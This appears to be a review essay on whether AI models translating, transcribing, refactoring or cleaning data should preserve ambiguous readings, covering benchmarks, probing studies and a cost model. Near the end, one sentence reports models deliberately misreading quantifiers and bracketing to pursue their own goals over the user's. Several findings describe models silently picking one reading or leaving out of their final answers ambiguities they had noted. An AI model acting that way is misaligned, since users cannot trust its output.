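# When AI models should carry ambiguity in their input forward instead of resolving it

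## What it means to carry ambiguity forward

People often use AI language models to turn existing material into another form, such as by translating a letter, transcribing a recording or a scanned page, refactoring a program (reorganising its code without changing what it does), or cleaning a spreadsheet. The text, audio, image, code or data that the model has to transform is the *source material*. It usually has one sensible reading, but sometimes it has two or more, and nothing available shows which is right. *Carrying ambiguity forward* means producing output from which the user can still recover those readings.

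Here is one case from each kind of work:

- A translator meets the sentence "I saw the man with a telescope." Either the speaker looked through the telescope or the man was holding it.
- In a recording, a doctor dictates a dose and mumbles the end of the number. The word is "fifteen" or "fifty".
- A comment in a program reads "customers aged 65 and over get the discount". The condition below it is `age > 65`, which leaves out everyone who is exactly 65.
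- A spreadsheet contains the date 03/04/2025, which is 3 April to a British reader and March 4 to an American one.

### Source material and instructions

In all four cases, the ambiguity is in the material the user provided. Instructions can be unclear too. For example, "clean up this column" might or might not include deleting bad rows. The user generally knows what they meant, though, so the model can resolve this with one question. But a user who passes on someone else's letter may know no more about the telescope than the model does.

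Most research on ambiguity in language models concerns ambiguous instructions. Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025), in *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, survey the field and define ambiguity as a property of user queries. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, describe a shift toward interactive systems that detect ambiguity and aim to resolve it. That aim suits a question with one intended meaning better than it suits translation, where the job may be to keep both meanings. Some findings about queries probably still apply to other tasks. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it, yet by default answer one version of it without comment. The same gap probably sometimes appears in translation and data cleaning, though that needs its own tests.

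*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) looks at ambiguity inside a passage. It contains 236 questions from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. In one of them, a speaker announces a ton of backstory and gets the reply "Drop the lore man." The reply could be an invitation to tell the backstory or a request to leave it out, and full credit requires both readings. The 17 models tested included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and even the strongest struggled with ambiguity. However, the questions test analysis, and a model that explained both readings of the reply might still pick one when translating it.

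Sometimes the user's instruction is also the source material the model must transform. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) studies requests such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", which a model must turn into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers.

### Ambiguity and its neighbours

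*Ambiguity* here means source material that has two or more readings, where the available evidence does not settle which is right. The first half of this definition is close to current usage in model research. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) gives models nearly the same definition, with examples such as "The chicken is ready to eat", where the chicken could be hungry or cooked. But it asks about the sentence "without extra context", and a model doing real work usually has context, such as the rest of the letter or the other rows of the spreadsheet.

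Philosophers of language also set context aside, since they treat ambiguity as a property of what words and sentences mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds." The grammar permits a reading in which the same person is in every accident, but nobody understands it that way. A translator who added a footnote about that reading would be *over-flagging*, which means marking as ambiguous something that the evidence settles. The second half of the definition rules this out.

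Deciding whether the evidence settles a reading is harder than it sounds. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents Claimify, a system that extracts factual claims from text, and its standard is whether a group of readers would likely agree on the interpretation. That is sensible, but the result depends on the group. Americans will agree that 03/04/2025 is March 4, while Britons will agree that it is 3 April, so a model that checks only its own uncertainty will miss cases like this. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites work by Chen and Zhang that distinguishes one person's uncertainty about an item from disagreement between people, and found that more context helps with the first and deliberation with the second. The same paper concludes that there is not yet a general, principled way to operationalise ambiguity.

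A model will also miss readings that it has no information about. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They call the set of alternatives that the input admits *world ambiguity*, and the subset that a given model has information about and can answer *model ambiguity*. On a standard set of ambiguous questions, even the strongest model they measured could reach substantially fewer answers, on average, than the questions admitted. A model's handling of source material has to be measured against world ambiguity, because the user loses the second reading whether the model suppressed it or never had it.

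Better models should close some of that gap, but they will not remove ambiguity altogether. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) credit Kees van Deemter's 1998 article "Ambiguity and Idiosyncratic Interpretation", in the Journal of Semantics, with the point that context cannot resolve every ambiguity. They add that preferring one interpretation of an ambiguous statement relies on biases, so a well-designed model should stay uncertain. For example, if a file contains a single date in which either number could be the month, and no trace of who typed it, even a very capable model cannot tell which number is the month, though calling the person who typed it might settle the question.

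Several other defects look like ambiguity. Bach's *Ambiguity* (1998) lists vagueness, unclarity, inexplicitness and indexicality (as when "I" refers to whoever is speaking). Four such defects matter most when a model transforms material.

Vagueness is a single meaning with blurred edges. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives "tall" as the standard case, since it names one property but has no exact height at which it begins. A word can be both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" might mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even emotional harm alone has borderline cases. Vague words often survive a transformation such as translation without special care, since most languages have a word about as vague as "tall". Problems arise when the output has to be precise, such as a height in centimetres.

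Missing information is different from ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is "aunt", which has one clear meaning but doesn't specify whether she is a mother's sister or a father's sister. Linguists have tests for telling such cases apart, many of which use one word in two ways at once. For example, "he is in therapy and the Mafia" sounds like a joke, which suggests that "in" has two senses. The tests are not decisive, and a paper by the linguist Sadock and a co-author describes a class of cases where they predict an ambiguity that, by common sense, isn't there. For a model, the missing detail matters mainly when the output needs it. Swedish has separate everyday words for the two kinds of aunt, so a translator into Swedish has two candidate outputs and no evidence for either. Missing information then has the same effect as ambiguity and should be treated the same way.

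A plain error is a mistake with one evident correction, like "teh" for "the". Some researchers classify errors as ambiguity. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), for example, uses a taxonomy by Jiang and de Marneffe in which typos and grammatical slips form a subtype called "Imperfection". It seems more useful to separate errors from ambiguity by whether there is one evident correction. The sentence "We will now accept returns after 30 days" is ambiguous because it may be correct as written, or "now" may be a typo for "not", which would give it the opposite meaning.

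Material is illegible when it is too damaged to yield any definite reading. If a lorry completely drowns out the doctor's number, the model has no candidate readings to preserve, so it can only mark the gap.

These categories are clear enough on paper, but three of the four opening cases straddle them. Only the telescope sentence is a textbook ambiguity, and one earlier sentence about the speaker's new telescope might settle it. The mumbled dose is an ambiguity if the sound narrows it to two words, illegible if the sound is worse, and settled if the drug comes in only one of the two strengths. (The doctor may also have misspoken, in which case a perfect transcript contains an error.)

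Either the comment or the condition in the code is wrong, but it is ambiguous which one. The program's behavior is unambiguous, because it runs and charges 65-year-olds full price.

The Stanford Encyclopedia ties ambiguity to a particular language or system of signs, so a sound that means "leaped" in English and "loved" in German does not count. By that standard, the date 03/04/2025 isn't ambiguous either, because it has exactly one meaning in each convention. Strictly speaking, the spreadsheet is missing a label that says which convention it uses. That distinction won't matter to the person who has to book a flight.

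### What a model can do with two readings

*Silent resolution* is output that fits only one reading of the input, with no sign that another existed. The cleaned spreadsheet, for example, contains 2025-04-03. A user who kept the original file could check the date, but nothing in the output gives them a reason to. Silent resolution can also happen in refactoring, even when the program's behaviour stays the same. A model that keeps `age > 65` and rewrites the comment to match has deleted the only hint that somebody may have wanted to include 65-year-olds. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for a closely related case, in which a model fixes one meaning for a contested term such as "hate speech". They do not object to every such choice, since a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful.

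*Marked choice* means choosing one reading and telling the user that a choice was made. How much the user can recover depends on the note. "Read as day/month/year; the source could also mean March 4" carries the ambiguity forward because it gives the user both readings. "Some dates were unclear" warns the user of a problem but doesn't identify the dates or their possible readings.

A model can also ask before it produces anything. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a format in which the model quotes the ambiguous phrase, explains why it could change the result, asks a question, and offers two readings, with the conventional one first where there is one. Tanjim and colleagues rate asking as the option with total user awareness and no risk if the model is wrong, and they rate quietly rewriting the query as high risk. Their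 rating of asking assumes that the user knows the answer, but someone cleaning a supplier's spreadsheet may simply guess, just as the model would have. And once the user has replied, the finished file shows only one date, so the next person to open it can't tell that the original was ambiguous.

Listing the readings means giving each one its own output. Saparina and Lapata train a model to do this for questions and database requests. It gives up to five interpretations, each stated in words and paired with its answer. The user can recover every reading on the list, but the list may omit some that the source allows. Stating each interpretation in words matters because two unlabelled Finnish translations of the telescope sentence would be useless to a client who reads no Finnish. The training also guards against over-flagging. On ambiguous inputs, the reward is recall, the share of valid answers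 that the model covers. On unambiguous inputs, it is precision, the share of the model's answers that are valid, so each spurious alternative lowers the score.

Finally, the output can itself be ambiguous. The French sentence "J'ai vu l'homme avec un télescope" has the same two readings as the English, and a cleaned spreadsheet can keep 03/04/2025 as text. The user can recover exactly what a reader of the source could, but without a warning that the output is ambiguous, so a hurried reader may settle on one reading, as they might have with the original. The output also has to keep the same readings without adding others. "I saw a man, and there was a telescope" fits both readings, but it also fits a telescope standing unused in the corner.

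Some systems leave out text they cannot disambiguate. When Claimify finds an ambiguity that context cannot resolve, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from it, even if parts of the sentence are clear. This avoids a false claim, but someone who sees only the list of claims cannot recover any reading of the sentence or tell that it existed.

### Forced choice

In a *forced choice*, the output form has no ordinary way to leave the question open. Grammatical gender is the best-studied case. Staliūnaitė and colleagues work with sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair." Here "they" leaves the mechanic's gender open, where "he" or "she" would make it clear, but a Spanish or French translation normally needs a masculine or feminine form. Under their guidelines for professional translators, both the masculine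 and feminine versions are correct.

They would like a model to be evenly uncertain in such cases, and they measure this by drawing 128 translations of each sentence. This is a good way to detect bias, but it doesn't help a person who receives only one translation. A model split fifty-fifty between a male and a female mechanic still outputs one of the two, so uncertainty inside the model does not by itself carry the ambiguity forward.

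A writer can sometimes avoid a forced choice by rewording. One dataset in the same study contains an English sentence about "the previous speakers". One Italian version uses *gli oratori*, which makes the speakers grammatically masculine, while another uses *le persone che mi hanno preceduto*, "the people who preceded me", and leaves their gender open. SQL gives the writer less room to reword. In the film example, the query must either put brackets around both genres or leave them out, and Saparina and Lapata see no natural single query that would cover both readings. A database column that accepts only valid dates also forces a choice, unless someone adds a second column for the original text. When rewording doesn't help, the model can still mark its choice, list the alternatives or ask.

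A *reference answer* is the output that a benchmark counts as correct. Saparina and Lapata note that standard datasets often supply one interpretation where several are equally plausible. A model that keeps several readings may then score lower than one that guesses the expected reading.

### Intended and accidental ambiguity

The ambiguity in all four opening cases is accidental. The speaker, the doctor, the programmer and the person who typed the date each meant one thing, and the only reason to keep both readings is that nobody can tell which is right. If the author explains, the model can drop the other reading.

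When the author intended the ambiguity, both readings are part of the content. Mercutio, dying in *Romeo and Juliet*, tells his friends to ask for him tomorrow and they will find him "a grave man". A translation that keeps only "serious" or only "buried" is wrong, and asking which sense Shakespeare meant misses the joke. Listing both senses is accurate but spoils it. The best result is a line with both senses in the new language, if the translator can find one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a more practical use, in which people with different goals can work together because a shared term fits all of those goals. A model that replaces such a term with a precise one may break the agreement it was asked to translate. The wording alone often won't show whether a phrase in a contract is a compromise or a drafting mistake, and the model then has to treat the author's intention as uncertain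 too.

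## Noticing that an input is ambiguous

A model can ask about or mention a second reading only if it has detected one. Often its output gives no sign that it has. The usual explanations are that a model writes a single output, that its training examples mostly showed a single answer, and that a strong expectation about likely text outweighs weak evidence for anything else. Only the effect of training has been tested fairly directly.

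### Why only one reading comes out

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token narrows what can follow. Once a French translation of the telescope sentence has begun "Avec un télescope, j'ai vu", the speaker is the one looking through it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, call this forced determinism and blame it for unwarranted guesses about ambiguous software requirements. They don't test the idea, and it can only be a partial explanation, because a single output can include two translations and a note.

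The evidence about training is better. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, which were further trained to answer requests. Each model translated each Chinese sentence into English 50 times. One phrase, 保护主人的猫, can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the first meaning 40% of the time and the second 42%. The tuned version gave the first meaning every time, while the tuned version of the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave the second every time. Someone using either tuned model would see the same meaning each time, and nothing in the output would lead them to suspect another.

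The tuned models also varied less on clear sentences, so tuning seems to reduce variation in general. This means the result doesn't quite show that tuning makes models ignore ambiguity. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, the spread of meanings (an entropy score that rises as the translations split into more groups) was 23% higher for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. In the tuned version it was 33% higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap fell from 23% to 16% after tuning. Tuning also changes many things at once, so the comparison can't single out one-answer examples as the cause. *Knowing but Not Showing* suggests that models learn to hide ambiguity because human raters reward direct answers. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it either.

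Mo and colleagues also have some evidence about expectations. A Chinese sentence with "help" and "that old man" can mean either that he gives help or that he receives it. The tuned Qwen3-8B had him giving help in all 50 translations. When "the weak" replaced "that old man", they received help in 78% of translations and gave it in 6%. The grammar is the same, so the difference presumably comes from what people usually write about the weak. However, the study did not measure how often people write about the weak in each role, and a handful of sentences is weak evidence. The preference is not always a fault, since a human reader would share it and often be right.

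### What the model's internal states contain

A model might register an ambiguity internally and still write only one reading. Mehrparvar and Pezzelle (2024) made an early attempt to check this in *Detecting and Translating Language Ambiguity with Multilingual LLMs*. They used M2M100, Facebook's translation model, to translate English sentences into 14 languages and back, and recorded its internal state in each direction. They then trained small networks to predict the second state from the first, and gave the pattern of prediction errors to a classifier. The classifier distinguished ambiguous sentences from clear ones with up to 94.94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With Persian alone, accuracy was only 57.81%.

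Mehrparvar and Pezzelle conclude that the model encodes ambiguity, but the classifier may simply be responding to extra wording in the clear sentences. For example, the clear version of "Andrei picked up the chair or the bag and the telescope" adds a comma and the word "both". They also checked some of the translations by hand. Among the ambiguous sentences that the classifier got wrong, the Italian version had lost the ambiguity in 44.68% of cases, and in most of those an Italian speaker could have kept it.

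In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. The probe was right 91–97% of the time, and very few neurons, sometimes only one, carried most of the signal. Changing the activity of those neurons shifted the models from answering ambiguous questions toward declining or asking for clarification.

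But neither study shows a model representing two readings. Many of the ambiguous questions in the probe study lacked a time or place, and a signal that a date is missing gives much less information than a list of candidate dates, which a translator would need.

### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to detect ambiguity is to ask the model whether the text has more than one reading. But the answer often depends more on the model's general tendency to say yes or no than on the text.

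Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called Orchid from 1,304 programming tasks. A model rewrote each task's requirement in four ways, each with a different source of ambiguity: a word, the grammar, the meaning of a phrase, or a missing detail. People checked 1,312 of the 5,216 results. One rewritten requirement is to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 2, 3], a program could return [1, 3] or [1, 2, 3]. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, whether each requirement was ambiguous and why.

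Precision, the share of "ambiguous" verdicts that were correct, was around 50% for most models. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would also score 50%, because each ambiguous requirement was paired with a clear one. Claude 3.5 came close to doing this. In one set of tasks it flagged 97% of the requirements with an ambiguous word and, based on its precision of 50.8%, about 94% of the clear ones. CodeLlama, an older and weaker model, missed most of the ambiguous requirements.

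Some of these false alarms may have been correct. The pipeline removed worked examples from the requirements before rewriting them, and such examples often clarify what a programmer meant, so some requirements labelled clear may have been ambiguous. The models are also old. Still, a detector that flags nearly everything is useless for deciding where to put a note.

Mo and colleagues got similar results in Chinese. Their dataset, CHA-Gen, has 2,414 ambiguous and 3,298 clear sentences and phrases, covering 18 grammatical patterns. DeepSeek-R1 screened machine-generated candidates, and two people reviewed those it judged ambiguous. Twelve models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, then answered yes or no to whether each item was ambiguous. Their accuracy ranged from 43% to 63%, and only two beat the 58% they would have scored by always answering "no".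 The items are short, have no surrounding context, and cover only grammatical ambiguity, so the figures may not apply to a sentence in a letter.

How often a model flags ambiguity can also change with the task. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, GPT-4 recognised only 15–27% of ambiguous trivia questions. In the Orchid tests it flagged 68–90% of ambiguous requirements, along with many clear ones. *Trick or Neat* (2025) found that most of the models it tested tended to answer yes, and that small changes to a sentence altered their judgments.

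Newer models do better in at least some settings. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two other models business tasks with three planted ambiguities, along with a list of possible ambiguity types. All four were nearly perfect at spotting contradictory information and imprecise definitions but had more mixed results on other types. However, the instructions told the models to name exactly three types, so they didn't have to decide whether anything was ambiguous and had no reason to flag everything.

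Asking a model to state the possible readings of an input helps more than asking whether the input is ambiguous, because a person can check the readings against the text. It is also a harder test. On one set of grammatical ambiguities, Claude 3.5 flagged 98% as ambiguous but identified the ambiguous phrase or set out the readings in only 25%.

Letting a model reason before it answers made the yes and no answers more balanced in the Chinese study, but didn't fix the problem. Mo and colleagues examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B and describe three kinds of failure:

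- It found only one reading. For a phrase that can mean "the gardener who tends the garden" or "take care of the garden's gardener", it wrote that no alternative existed.
- It called something ambiguous for the wrong reason, such as "scientific evidence" being an abstract idea that people understand differently.
- It found both readings and then discarded one. It saw that a phrase could mean "all the damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery", decided that the first was more natural, and answered that the phrase was unambiguous.

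The last failure is the most relevant to translation or data cleaning, because the model had both readings and discarded one before reporting. Prompting the model for every plausible reading, with a likelihood for each, might prevent this, though the study did not test it.

### Sampling several outputs

Users can also look for ambiguity without asking the model about the text. They run the same task several times with some randomness, group the outputs by meaning, and treat disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. In the Chinese translation experiment, a classifier grouped the 50 translations by meaning. On average, translations of ambiguous sentences varied more in meaning than translations of clear ones in all 11 models tested.

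When a model's answers are programs, a computer can compare them by running them. Yang and colleagues had each model write five programs per requirement, ran them on the same tests, and counted how many pairs behaved differently. On one set of tasks, the share of GPT-4's pairs that differed rose from 14% for clear requirements to 28% for ambiguous ones. But 24% of CodeLlama's pairs differed even on clear requirements, so a given rate means little unless we know what is normal for that model.

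Sampling also misses a lot of ambiguity. It would have missed the ambiguity in the cat phrase for the tuned models that translated it the same way 50 times. It also can't reveal a reading that the model has no information about, which is the gap that Tang and colleagues measured. Comparing different models can partly address both problems. For example, the two Qwen models would have given different readings of the cat phrase. But models with similar training may share a preference.

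Sampling can even miss an ambiguity because the model preserved it. Mo and colleagues found relatively little extra variation for sentences with an unclear pronoun, probably because the English translation can often leave the pronoun just as unclear. When it does, all 50 translations agree and all are ambiguous. So agreement between outputs doesn't show that the source had only one reading, and someone still has to check whether the shared output is ambiguous.

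### Making small changes to the input

Another method is to vary the input as well, by having a model reword it several times and comparing the results. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, argue that this can remove the ambiguity it is meant to detect, because a model has to interpret a sentence before rewording it. If it rewords the telescope sentence as "I used a telescope to see the man", every later output will agree, and the original will look clear.

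Their alternative is to make small edits without interpreting the text. It works on questions, in four steps:

1. Fixed rules edit the question. They swap a word for a dictionary synonym, expand "who's" to "who is", put "Hey so" in front, or turn "Who won?" into "Which person won?"
2. The model answers the original question five times and each edited version once.
3. A smaller language model scores how strongly each pair of answers imply each other, from 0 to 1.
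4. A formula turns those scores into one number for the whole set of answers.

The formula is U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ), where the λs are the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the agreement scores. In effect, U counts groups of answers. It is 1 if all the answers agree completely and 2 if they split into two groups with no agreement between them.

A second version uses the model's internal signals to choose which words to edit. The researchers tested both versions on four sets of questions, using models from three families with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range across model families. The sampling column applies the formula used for the edits to ten answers to the unedited question.

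| Questions | Asking directly | Sampling only | Rule-based edits | Edits guided by internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA: 200 from conversations about a passage | 0.51–0.54 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.58–0.63 |
| AmbigQA: 500 trivia questions, each with a Wikipedia passage | 0.50–0.55 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.53–0.56 |
| AQuA: 720 about photographs, where it may be unclear which object is meant | 0.36–0.72 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.75–0.79 | 0.71 |
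| VQ-FA: 720 about photographs, where it may be unclear which part is meant | 0.48–0.56 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.59–0.64 |

Small edits usually beat the other two methods, but outside AQuA all of the scores are low, and on the trivia questions they are sometimes no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues think the Wikipedia passage steers the model to one answer however the question is worded. If so, the methods may also work poorly on long documents, where there is always surrounding text.

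In a test of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on AQuA, letting a model freely reword the questions lowered AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637, slightly below the 0.644 from sampling the original question unedited. The measured uncertainty on ambiguous questions also fell below that of sampling alone. In a second test, a language model applied fixed rules that a simple program had been following, and AUROC dropped by between 0.013 and 0.04 on all four datasets. Both tests suggest that rewording removes ambiguity, but the evidence is indirect, and the larger effect comes from one small model on one dataset. This supports checking the original text for ambiguity before a model summarises it, tidies it or corrects its grammar.

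The edits can also remove an ambiguity. The synonym rule takes its replacements from the most common sense of a word, so it might turn Mercutio's "a grave man" into "a solemn man", which removes the second meaning just as a model's rewording would. The method probably works better for unclear references than for words with two senses.

The rule-based version worked best on AQuA, but even there, with Gemma-3-27B, it missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones as ambiguous. Most of the missed questions involved an unclear reference, and for many of those the model kept giving the same one or two answers despite the edits. Many of the wrongly flagged questions were about counting or fine visual detail, where the answers varied because the task was hard.

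A model's internal signals may contain more information about ambiguity than any of these methods extract. On AmbigQA, asking Llama 3.1 8B directly whether questions were ambiguous gave an AUROC of 0.545, while Zhang and colleagues' probe of the same model classified questions from the same collection with 90.65% accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and didn't have to handle Wikipedia passages. But it suggests that a model can fail to report an ambiguity that its internal state partly reflects.

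### Acting on it

*Knowing but Not Showing* measured the gap between recognising an ambiguity and acting on it, using ten models and 1,000 trivia questions. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, they typically did so more than 95% of the time, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of responses. Adding relevant passages made clarifying questions even rarer. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of the gap reflects a bias towards saying yes, but that bias can't explain why they almost never asked for clarification.

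*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models working with data. In one task, the original instruction was to predict the column "count" in a bicycle-hire dataset. The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a plausible decoy called "val_2", and changed the instruction to "predict value". Across 51 tasks of this kind, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, built a working system for the wrong column in 39–63% of runs. In their final answers, the models flagged the choice in a way that let the user change it at most 4% of the time, even though they had sometimes acknowledged the ambiguity in their working notes.

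Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong column in 39% of runs. When researchers let it ask one question first but told it to ask sparingly, it asked in 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones. So it could detect this ambiguity almost perfectly, but by default it didn't tell the user. This did not hold for every model or every kind of gap in the instructions. Under the same prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked when the instructions left out how the work would be scored.

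A good outcome doesn't prove that a model noticed an ambiguity. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases in which an instruction contained an ambiguous verb such as "reconcile", which could mean reporting a discrepancy or doing more. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any case, but some happened to choose the safer meaning, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". Models also make the opposite mistake. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) found that they can recognise when they need to step in with a question or a correction, but also step in when they already have enough information to act.

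Models sometimes resolve an ambiguity even when they are told about it. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 prompts about situations such as a supervisor who has turned cold for no stated reason. They gave each one to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025, with an instruction that described the situation as ambiguous. Only 9 of the 72 responses preserved the uncertainty. The other 63 gave advice that assumed one explanation, often after hedges like "maybe" or "it seems".

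The rule for preserving uncertainty was strict, however. A response failed if it recommended any action that presupposed one reading, even if it had discussed several. By a looser standard, 29 of the 72 responses settled on a single account of what had happened. One researcher coded the responses and did not measure agreement with a second coder, so the exact share is uncertain. People asking about a cold supervisor also want advice, unlike most people who send a letter for translation.

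## Deciding whether to choose a reading, ask, or carry the ambiguity forward

When a model notices two readings of its input, every response has a drawback. A question interrupts the user, a list of alternatives takes longer to read, and a confident guess is sometimes wrong. One way to decide is to estimate the expected loss of each response, meaning how much inconvenience and error it would cause on average over many similar cases, and choose the response with the lowest.

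### Comparing expected costs

Let p be the chance that the likelier reading is right, and L the cost of a mistake that nobody notices in time. The four responses then cost:

- Silent resolution: (1 − p)L. It costs nothing when the model guesses right and L when it guesses wrong.
- Marked choice: n + r(1 − p)L. Writing and reading the note costs n. The note prevents some of the loss, but a share r remains, because some users will skip the note or check it badly.
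- Carrying the ambiguity forward: c + eL. Here c is the reader's extra effort, and e is the chance that the reader settles on the wrong reading anyway.
- Asking: a, the cost of the interruption.

A note that names both readings also carries the ambiguity forward. It counts as a marked choice here because the output defaults to one reading. The third line is for output that leaves the choice to the reader.

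Suppose L is 100. Adding a note brings a loss of 1 but cuts the expected loss to 30% of what it was. Carrying the ambiguity forward has an expected loss of 5, which is 3 plus a 2% chance of losing 100 through reader error. Asking brings a loss of 8.

| p | Silent resolution | Marked choice | Carrying forward | Asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 5 | 8 | Silent resolution |
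| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 8 | Marked choice |
| 0.5 | 50 | 16 | 5 | 8 | Carrying forward |

If p = 0.5 and the output can't preserve the ambiguity, as with a database column that accepts only valid dates, asking is the best remaining option. With these numbers, choosing a reading silently is best only when p is above about 0.986, and carrying the ambiguity forward is best when p is below about 0.867. If carrying it forward is impossible, asking is best when p is below about 0.767.

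The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that there are exactly two readings, that mistaking either for the other is equally bad, that the user knows the answer to the question, and that the model has the correct value of p.

The last assumption is the weakest. The tuned Qwen models that translated the cat phrase the same way 50 times would presumably estimate p as close to 1. If a model estimates p as 0.995 when it is really 0.9, choosing a reading silently has an expected loss of 10 instead of 0.5, while a needless note has a loss of only 1. So a model with an uncertain estimate should lean towards adding the note, at least when notes are rare.

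Assuming that both errors are equally harmful is often unrealistic too. Say a doctor's mumbled dose is "fifty" with 90% probability and "fifteen" otherwise, and that we score the harm of an overdose at 1,000 and of an underdose at 50. Writing "fifty" then has an expected harm of 100, and writing "fifteen" has one of 45. But a transcript is a record of what the doctor said, so the model should leave the number open or ask rather than write the less likely word because it is safer.

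### What moves the numbers

The ranking of the responses depends on L. If L is 2, silent resolution has the lowest expected loss even when the readings are equally likely. If L is 1,000, carrying the ambiguity forward has an expected loss of 23, because the 2% chance of reader error now adds 20, while asking has an expected loss of 8. The two are equal at L = 250.

The 2% error rate depends on a later reader knowing more than the model, which is plausible for a pharmacist who has the patient's records. A reader who has only the transcript might guess wrong half the time. The loss from carrying the ambiguity forward is then 53 at p = 0.5, slightly more than the loss from guessing silently. Even that reader can benefit from knowing about the ambiguity. For example, someone who knows that a meeting is on either 4 March or 3 April can keep both days free.

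Whether the original survives also matters. If the cleaned spreadsheet keeps the old date column next to the new one, anyone who suspects an error can check the original, and the mistake does less harm. If the model overwrites the file, the same mistake may be permanent. Keeping the old column is usually easy, so a model can often lower L before it chooses a reading.

Repetition matters most in data work. Suppose a model is 99% sure of a date's format, and each wrong date counts as a loss of 1. For a single date, the expected loss is 0.01, so the model doesn't need to add a note. For a column of 1,000 dates in the same format, the expected loss is 10, and one note for the whole column reduces it to 4. For 10,000 dates, the expected loss is 100 if the model silently picks a format, 31 if it adds a note, and still 8 if it asks a single question. The model is equally sure of the format in all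 three cases, but a wrong guess about a column spoils every row. A thousand unrelated ambiguities are harder to deal with, because each needs its own note and people stop reading long lists of notes.

Asking only works if someone is there and knows the answer. If the user knows with probability q, the expected loss from asking is a plus (1 − q) times the expected loss from the next-best response. In the example at p = 0.5 with a closed output, the next-best response is a marked choice, with an expected loss of 16, so asking is worthwhile only if the user knows more than half the time. For a job that runs overnight, a question may delay the work by a day. The model can reduce the delay by finishing everything the question doesn't affect and putting all its questions in one message.

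The person interrupted by a question is often not the person harmed by a misreading. A question about a prescription interrupts the user, but a wrong dose harms the patient. A user's preference for fewer questions is therefore a better guide for wording a party invitation than for handling a prescription. The model may also benefit from the reading it chooses. Saparina and Lapata cite work by Choi and co-authors in which models deliberately misread quantifiers and bracketing to advance their own goals over the user's. If the model marked its choice, the user could at least catch this.

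### What happens in later steps

The output of one model is often the input to another. For example, one model transcribes a call, another summarises the transcript, and a third copies the summary into a customer database. If a number in the call is unclear and the first model writes "fifty" without noting the doubt, the later models have no reason to question it. An ambiguity check at the end won't help, because by then the text isn't ambiguous.

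Notes can also get lost. If each step has a 90% chance of keeping a note, the note has only a 59% chance of surviving five steps. A remark in the chat reply is especially likely to be lost, since the next program usually receives the file without the conversation. A marker in the transcript or a second column in the spreadsheet is more likely to stay with the data.

Two branches of a pipeline can also resolve the same ambiguity differently. The accounts department's file might date a delivery 3 April and the warehouse's file 4 March. Each file is internally consistent, so the error may go unnoticed until someone compares them or the lorry arrives with nobody there to receive it.

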